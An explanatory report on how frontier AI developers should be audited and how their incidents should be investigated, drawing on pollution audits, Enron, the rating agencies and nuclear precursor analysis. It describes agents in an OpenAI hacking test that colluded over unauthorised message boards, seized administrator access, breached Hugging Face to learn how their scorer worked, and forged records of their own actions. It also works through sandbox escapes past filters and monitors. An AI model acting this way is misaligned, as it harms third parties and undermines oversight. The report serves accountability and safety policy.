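Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had reported most readings as just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

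| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings wrongly reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

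The plants also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants put less pollution into the water. Air pollution didn't clearly fall, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average fall. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants had good reason to respond, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants.

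The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI audits too, because it concerns how auditors respond to whoever controls their income. The repeat measurements are harder to copy. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent teams testing whether Heron, Larkfield's current model, would deceive its developers might use different tests and honestly disagree. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with the second team, they would have a reason to copy its methods, and both teams could then miss the same flaw.

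Some claims about AI have a correct answer that a second team can check. The team can check whether the monitors recorded every action, or repeat a sample of staged escapes on a stored copy of the model. For other claims, somebody could plant faults and see whether the auditors find them. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman. At Larkfield, the review board's staff could hide ten gaps in a copy of the monitoring records. Auditors who read the raw logs should find most of them, while auditors who rely on the company's summary would find none. The staff should use a copy because a real gap in the monitoring of a Class 4 system could be dangerous.

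AI audits also need to be rechecked at a higher rate than the audits in Gujarat. If an auditor there falsified ten readings, each with a 20% chance of being measured again, the colleges had about an 89% chance of rechecking at least one. At the same rate, an AI auditor who carries out three audits a year would have only a 49% chance of having any of them rechecked. There are so few audits of frontier developers that a second team could recheck part of every one.

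### Enron and the oversight of auditors

Enron, an American energy company, used off-the-books partnerships to hide debts and losses. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. After Enron complained about an Andersen partner who had objected to its accounting, Andersen removed him from his role on the account.

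Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Clients left its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and the firm collapsed after it was convicted in 2002 for destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits of listed companies and can fine or bar auditors. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board. The law also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made the lead partner on an audit step aside after five years. Members of an audit team must wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now chooses the auditor.

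The PCAOB reported that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate fell to 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, it fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors choose riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. An inadequate audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were false. But the rates are still high after two decades of oversight.

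The body that oversees auditors also needs protection from the firms it inspects. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB, the US audit overseer, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Scholl adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. An overseer of AI auditors would have the same problem. If only three or four organisations can examine a frontier developer, the threat to strike one off isn't very convincing.

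### The rating agencies before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid government-recognized credit-rating agencies to rate them. If one agency refused to give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another. The commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

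A lack of expertise does not fully explain the agencies' poor performance. Duflo and colleagues cite research on one agency, where an internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than the team closer to the business. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, long after the people who issued the ratings had earned their bonuses. As Scholl argues, the penalties came too late and were too small to outweigh the market share a strict agency would have lost.

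### Licensed private verifiers

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market in private regulators for AI. Fathom, a non-profit, has proposed a similar system. As Scholl describes it, the government sets the safety outcomes developers must achieve and licenses independent verification organisations to check them. A developer that opts in must obtain a certificate from a verifier, and gets partial protection from lawsuits in return. A verifier whose clients fall short can lose its licence.

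The best argument for this system is that governments struggle to hire enough AI experts and to update their rules as quickly as the technology changes. Private verifiers can pay more and try different methods, and one that invents a better test can win business with it. Elected officials would still decide how much safety the public is entitled to. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that this division would protect technical findings from politics.

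Scholl doubts that it would, since the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. He mainly objects that verifiers would do the minimum the government requires and then compete on speed and cost. Buyers normally want strict checks because they bear the risk themselves, as with a building that might burn down. But some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked product with more features, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. He also notes that Fathom's version omits Hadfield and Clark's idea that a private regulator could impose serious penalties without having to drop a paying client.

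Supporters can reply that the government would inspect the verifiers and withdraw licences from lenient ones. This could work for frequent failures, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, because officials could compare the records of different verifiers' clients. It works badly for tail risks. If each of a verifier's four clients had a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe every year, there would be about an 82% chance that none of them had one in five years. The government would have to judge verifiers by something it can observe sooner, such as how many planted faults each one finds.

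Scholl also considers random assignment, which people proposed for rating agencies, but objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. The Gujarat results suggest a way around this, because auditors there could not compete for clients but could earn more by being accurate. An overseer could likewise send more work to the verifiers that find the most planted faults. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the overseer rather than the developer, which would keep much of the benefit Hadfield and Clark want.

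Without some such change, Scholl's objection is convincing. Protection from lawsuits would even make a lenient certificate more valuable to a developer.

### The evaluators in 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They also gave approximate staff figures, which, together with the available financial figures, show that the non-profits are small.

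| Organisation | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 21–50 | Donations, including $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, in 2024 |
| Apollo Research | 15–20 | Start-up grant of about $1.5 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2023 |
| AVERI | 14 planned | $7.5 million raised towards a target of $13 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year from the government |

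METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Most evaluation organisations rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Philanthropic money can also have ties to developers. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. AVERI, which promotes audits, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, who is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but an audit report should still disclose such gifts.

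Commercial evaluators can have closer ties to AI developers. Anthropic works with Faculty, whose owner, Accenture, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's AI to business customers. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire, which now has access to models inside OpenAI. Neither tie shows that anyone's findings are biased, but a financial auditing firm would have trouble justifying either one.

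Small organisations can become dependent on a developer even if it pays them no fee. If Apollo still has 15 to 20 staff, the six it plans to send to OpenAI make up 30% to 40% of its workforce, and an early end to the project would leave those six without their main work.

People also move between AI developers and the organizations that evaluate them. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI. METR grew out of a research group founded by Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI and now sits on its Safety and Security Committee. Tomek Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni at Apollo, when they led an influential 2025 paper on monitoring how AI models reason. Both later joined OpenAI. These moves spread scarce expertise, but an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to annoy it.

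### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | The auditor's income no longer depends on one client's goodwill | The developer may still choose the auditor and control access |
| Random assignment | The developer cannot shop for leniency | It needs several qualified auditors |
| Rotation | A new auditor may notice what the last one accepted | The developer can pick another lenient firm, and knowledge is lost |
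| Cooling-off periods | Auditors have less reason to please a future employer | They shrink an already small pool of experts |
| Auditor of auditors | Someone checks the quality of the audits | It may be unwilling to close one of very few firms |
| Government evaluators | They need no fees from developers | They depend on political support and often on voluntary access |

Pooled funding and random assignment of auditors work best together. Pooling the money does little if Larkfield can still pick its favourite auditor. If auditors are assigned at random but Larkfield still negotiates the fee, it can bargain the fee down until nobody can afford to do the work properly. A modest levy of 0.1% of Larkfield's $2 billion revenue would raise $2 million a year, enough for two audits if each takes five people ten weeks and costs $1 million.

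Insurers could also pay for audits, which Brundage and colleagues find promising because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. But a policy has a maximum payout. An insurer that owes at most $500 million has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, so insurer-funded audits suit moderate risks better than extreme ones.

Rotation is the weakest remedy on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from inventing readings. In the United States, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of audit firms after Enron, but Congress required only that partners rotate.

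Finance's rules on auditor independence need some adjustment for AI. Financial auditors commonly consider their independence threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An evaluator with five equal clients would get 20% from each, so specialists in frontier AI would struggle to stay under that limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary. When a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, they would also let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit, as long as someone else leads the audit. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company. They could also sign their findings personally, a practice that has improved the quality of financial audits.

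Government evaluators are the best check on private auditors, who have a reason to soften their findings, and they can also examine classified threats. They shouldn't be the only check, because a government that wants its own country's companies to win the AI race may not welcome bad news about them. The most reliable arrangement available now would combine funding through a levy, assignment of auditors by an outside body, and repeat checks by a government institute. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, but in November OpenAI was still choosing its own assessors.

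### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on the employees who talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face breach.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. In a post reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said nobody had told him what he did wrong or put anything in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property,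 which he denied. In a joint letter, the three fired researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. According to the open letter, she had also told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports.

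OpenAI denied that safety concerns had played any part in the firings. In a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that many of the company's researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It has not published the evidence.

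The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. It did not, and six weeks later it named METR as one of its assessors. But Apollo must involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee makes contact, which gives anyone who followed the news in October another reason to keep quiet.

Even moderate fear among employees can deprive auditors of most of their informal evidence. Suppose 30 Larkfield engineers know about an unreported incident. If each independently has a 10% chance of telling the auditors, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. If fear reduces each engineer's chance to 1%, the auditors' chance of hearing about it falls to 26%.

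### Protecting contact between staff and auditors

A company needs to protect its secrets, and an employee shouldn't be able to excuse a leak to a rival by calling it a safety concern. A clear rule can separate safety reports from leaks. Under a hypothetical policy, Larkfield lets any employee give the appointed auditors any information relevant to the audit, through a secure channel that managers cannot read. The auditors must keep what they receive confidential, so using the channel doesn't count as a leak. The policy doesn't cover sending the same material to anyone else, copying model weights or reading a colleague's email without permission.

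If Larkfield wants to dismiss an employee who has been an official contact for the auditors in the past year, it must first give the review board's staff its written reasons and evidence. The employee sees the allegations and can answer them. The staff then report whether the case for dismissal depends on the employee's protected contact with the auditors. If there is an urgent security threat, Larkfield can suspend the employee's access immediately, but it must keep paying them while the staff review the case.

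This procedure would reveal to the company the names of employees who contacted the auditors confidentially. Those employees can instead ask the auditors to confirm the contact privately to the board's staff, who can examine a dismissal without telling Larkfield why they chose it. The staff also examine a random sample of other dismissals, so that Larkfield can't infer from an examination that the employee contacted the auditors.

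## Investigating incidents and near misses

Investigations start from something that went wrong, whereas audits examine a developer's routine work. For tail risks, the most useful incidents to investigate are precursors, because they provide the best available data on catastrophes that have not happened. A precursor is an incident that could have become a catastrophe if further safeguards had failed.

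Suppose the relief valve on the storage tank beside the town sticks once in ten years, the pressure alarm then fails one time in ten, and when the alarm is silent the operators miss the rising pressure one time in ten. The chance of a rupture is 1 in 1,000 a year. If a worse valve sticks every year, the chance rises to 1 in 100, but the plant will still probably go a decade without a rupture. Over that decade, the maintenance log will show the valve sticking about ten times instead of once, so anyone who reads it can identify the more dangerous tank before it ruptures.

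### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal cut the flow of water to a steam generator at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio that was about six months old. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before it stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. According to the original precursor file of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the cause was a relay missing from the valve's control circuit.

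The operators' gauges seemed to contradict each other. Pressure was falling, as it would in a leak, but the water level in the pressuriser, the tank below the valve, was rising. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island found that the operators had wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because they relied on the rising level. The operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and there were no serious consequences.

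Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the reactor was close to full power. The operators made the same mistake about the water level, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. The two events started almost identically, according to the editor's introduction to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* by Derivan, who was shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the first event.

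Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, and the NRC each investigated the Davis-Besse event. Neither told other plants what their operators should do if the same thing happened there. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that operators needed more precise instructions, but the President's Commission found that his warning "fell between the cracks". Relief valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants, and it had not informed its customers. Many people knew some of this, but it seems no one was responsible for telling the operators of other reactors.

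The commission thought the accident could have been prevented if the company had heeded the engineer's memos. The NRC's staff were less sure. They thought a year's notice would probably have been enough time, but admitted that they had put little emphasis on operating procedures before the accident. They also noted that the memos did not cover other errors, such as the failure to close the backup valve. The commission has the better argument about the reactor, because the core would have stayed covered if the operators had left the emergency cooling running. The staff's doubts are mostly about whether the NRC would have listened.

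### How the nuclear regulator rates a near miss

In 1978 a review committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse accident precursors systematically. The NRC set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and released the programme's first major report in 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

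Nuclear plants must report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A contractor screens out about 85% of the reports, and analysts study the rest using a computer model of the plant concerned. They enter what failed, then calculate the probability that the remaining barriers would also have failed, resulting in core damage. If equipment was broken but wasn't needed during that time, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the usual threshold for a precursor at 1 in a million. Events that reach 1 in 1,000 are "significant precursors", which the NRC reports to Congress.

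The chance that each of these events would lead to core damage was estimated only later. For the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, the estimate is 1 in 1,000. In March 1978, faulty instruments at Rancho Seco, a plant in California, misled operators until a steam generator boiled dry. The estimate for that event is 3 in 10. A month later, relief valves on the steam lines failed to close properly at the reactor that would melt down the following year, and the estimate for that event is 6 in 1,000.

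Rating incidents matters because a simple count can mislead. US nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the NRC identified ten precursors that year. Over ten years it found 74, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others. An operator that halved its minor incidents would report far fewer incidents but have almost the same risk.

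### An AI near miss with three barriers

Larkfield, the invented developer, has three barriers between its Heron agents and the outside world. A sandbox confines each agent, a network filter blocks internet access, and monitors alert staff, who can stop an agent.

One night an agent escapes from its sandbox, and the filter stops it. To rate the incident, Larkfield's analysts treat the sandbox as failed and ask about the other two barriers. They estimate that the filter fails 1 time in 20. The rebuilt monitors missed 6 of 200 staged escapes, or 3%. The chance that the escape would have reached an outside company is therefore

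0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, or about 1 in 670

In a second incident, a software update switches off the monitors for a weekend, but no agent escapes. If the chance of an escape that weekend was 1 in 500, the outage added about 1 in 10,000 to the chance of harm (0.002 × 0.05 × 0.97). The first incident is about 15 times as serious, although the second might well have caused more alarm among staff.

The multiplication assumes that the filter and the monitors fail independently. An engineer then points out that the same administrator password controls both. If an escaped agent has a 1 in 50 chance of finding that password, it can switch off both barriers at once, and the estimate becomes

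0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.021, or about 1 in 47

The shared password makes the incident 14 times as serious as first calculated. Testing each barrier separately would not have revealed this. Investigators should therefore check what the barriers have in common, such as a password, server, supplier or team, before multiplying their failure probabilities.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and discovered one another through a shared internal service that supplied them with software.

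METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used an unauthorised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of its production systems and copied four private code repositories.

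About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Many also tried to forge the records of their own actions, because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. About 7% of the transcripts contained forged entries, all of them small experiments.

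OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In its technical report, OpenAI traced the first message board to training runs in May. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders linked the activity to the hacking test and to a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders found the compromise, rebuilt the service and restricted it. When the tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. A new message board appeared on 8 July.

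Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Much as at Davis-Besse, people inside the organisation had seen the dangerous pattern, treated the immediate fault and carried on, while those who could have acted on it did not have all the information.

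A precursor rating on 27 June would have required someone to check which barriers were left. The shared service had already weakened more than one barrier, because agents used it both to communicate and to reach the internet. Unlike mechanical parts such as the valve that stuck in Ohio, the agents also shared what they learned. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap, there would be about an 11% chance that at least one found a gap and could tell the others. Analysts who rate an AI incident need to consider the whole group of agents, because the figure for a single agent can be far too low.

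OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can pause a test. Staff now receive its most serious alerts around the clock and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue, which is the opposite of what happened on 27 June. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but no outsider has confirmed this.

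### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the breach, with the security company CrowdStrike among its advisers. It also let in two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

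The three received around 1,300 transcripts in total, including the agents' raw reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they objected that the data was incomplete, OpenAI used a broader search to supply nearly 1,200, some of them already in the first set. METR says the visits beyond the planned two days substantially deepened its understanding. OpenAI deserves credit for allowing them.

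The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Deactivating a dangerous model makes sense, but it also prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same thing again, or something worse. They also had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request it.

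OpenAI also set the period under review, which formally ran from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. It excluded the message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. None covered how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The outsiders could therefore explain in detail what the agents did that week, but could not judge whether OpenAI had made a repeat unlikely.

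OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the basic scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from what the report notes. METR also admitted that its investigators had worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not have depended on being invited back.

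Another weakness was that the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. Besides making the errors and omissions that Greenblatt described, the agents sometimes took the attackers' excuses at face value, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. Next time, investigators should at least use a model from a different developer as well, and compare the two sets of findings.

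### Who found each incident

OpenAI's report covers several incidents besides the breach, and the public learned of them at very different speeds.

| Incident in 2026 | Who found it | Who heard about it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in training set up a message board, May | An OpenAI team saw some of the activity around 26 May | The public, at a security conference on 5 August |
| Agents gained administrator access to a shared service, 26 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders found the compromise on 5 July | The supplier of the service heard about the flaw on 6 July, and the public by 26 August |
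| Agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Police and the public, by 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents and told Hugging Face on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July |
| Agents took control of some of OpenAI's research infrastructure, 19 July | A monitoring tool, the same day | The public, on 5 August |

The victim, Hugging Face, made the quickest disclosure, announcing the attack three days after it ended without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. The two companies discovered that they were dealing with the same incident three days later, when they compared stolen credentials.

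About ten weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and its public disclosure. If the agents had broken into only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might not have heard about the incident until the company chose to tell them. A company can report only what it has understood, so statutory deadlines, which the next section covers, depend on somebody inside recognising that an incident is serious.

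METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Each developer can see only its own cases, much as each Babcock & Wilcox customer knew only about its own stuck valve.

### Who should investigate

A company-commissioned inquiry can start quickly. METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI eight days after the company admitted its role, and published four weeks later. A public body would have struggled to move that fast. But the company decides whether to hold an inquiry, and can leave out whatever reflects badly on its managers.

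METR had proposed a broader investigation before this one began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted outsiders to establish what happened, then examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures addressed the cause. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and proposed a narrower one first to give the public the basic facts.

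An independent accident board could investigate AI incidents without a company's invitation. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony after an air crash. Manufacturers help establish the facts, but the board writes the conclusions. It cannot fine anyone, and lawyers cannot use its report as evidence in a suit for damages, so companies have less reason to fight its findings. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to grant this level of access and editorial independence voluntarily, or legislators to require it for incidents above a set severity.

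The drawbacks are slowness and a shortage of experts. Air-crash investigations often take more than a year, by which time a developer may have released several new models, so a board for AI would need to publish early findings. It would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as evaluators and developers. It would also need the power to order a company to preserve its logs and a secure copy of the model involved.

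Accident boards mostly hear about accidents, so aviation relies on confidential reports to learn about near misses. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. People are more willing to report to NASA because it does not regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. The reports can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people didn't report it.

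A similar system for AI would give an engineer a place to report an alert that colleagues had dismissed. Removing names would protect the engineer better than the employer, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess the company.

These models suit different kinds of incidents, so relying on only one would be a mistake. Confidential reporting suits the many small events, a commissioned inquiry can establish facts quickly, and an accident board should take over when an incident harms outsiders or leaves only one barrier intact. Legislators should set that threshold in advance, and the board should be able to check the developer's own ratings, because developers have a strong incentive to understate how close a near miss came to causing harm.

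### Secrecy and the public

The nuclear industry responded to Three Mile Island by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends plant operators confidential reports on incidents. No such channel existed in 1977. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), the institute was also meant to encourage the industry to police itself and head off tighter federal regulation. In 2002, inspectors found serious damage to the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. The NRC rates that event at 6 in 1,000, worse than the one in 1977. The public learned of the institute's report on it only because somebody leaked it.

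Engineers will admit more if their names are not published, and unfixed security flaws need to stay private, as they do in an audit report. Companies may also share more with one another if rivals cannot use the information in their advertising. These are good reasons to keep some details confidential, but they do not justify hiding that an incident occurred. The NRC gives the plant's name, the date and the rating for each precursor it publishes, and it still receives more than a hundred reports a year. Those reports are compulsory, however, so the NRC's experience does not show that companies would keep reporting to a voluntary system that published the same details.

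Investigators should therefore keep secret who made the report and any details an attacker could use, but tell the public what failed, which barriers remained and who is fixing the problem. At Larkfield, the report of the weekend without monitors would go into a confidential pool for all developers, and the incident would be included in a public annual count. The escape, rated 1 in 47, would go to outside investigators. Larkfield would have to publish the rating and how the shared password affected it as soon as engineers had given each barrier its own password.

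## What laws and voluntary agreements require

Larkfield and its duty to publish the rating of its near miss are both invented, and no US state imposes any duty like it. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

The table compares the main laws, bills and pledges. It describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, as introduced in July 2026, and the California bills SB 813 and AB 1405 in their 2025 versions.

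| Instrument | Who is covered | Outside review | What is published | Incident deadline | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model trained on over 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million a year | Yearly audit of compliance with the Act, by an auditor the developer hires | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Mostly 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 |
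| California SB 53 | As in Illinois | None required | Safety framework and a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in Illinois | None required | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Developers that opt in | Licensed private bodies certify models | No general duty | None | Loss of the certificate | Bill |
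| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | None required | Register of auditors | None | None for developers | Bill |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Under the code, outside evaluation of each such model, with exceptions | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
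| FRONTIER Act | Large developers: over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Very large: over $5 billion and $10 billion | Yearly audit against the developer's own framework. For very large developers, a licensed verifier also reports at least every six months on whether safeguards are adequate | Summaries and redacted reports within 30 days | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Audits a year after enactment, verifiers later |
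| White House Accord | Six signatories | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no set standard or schedule | Nothing required | None | None | September 2026 |

### What the states require

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois follow nearly the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They require large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. Early drafts of the California and New York laws also required audits, but legislators removed that requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in the country to require audits.

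The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require auditors to read it on site and take no copies. The lead auditor signs a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how it could improve.

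The Act mostly requires a developer to follow a framework it wrote itself, so a company can pass by following a weak one. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and even the state's attorney general is entitled only to a redacted report. The Act also protects safety staff who report a danger to the authorities or to certain colleagues, but it doesn't list the auditor as a protected recipient, which is a serious omission after the dispute over OpenAI employees' contact with outside evaluators.

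MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the late start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise that audits will need.

The two California bills would have regulated the reviewers. SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in court. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to join a public register and let anyone report their misconduct. Neither bill would have required developers to undergo an audit. Illinois does require audits, but it has no register of AI auditors and no body that checks their work.

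### The deadlines and the Hugging Face breach

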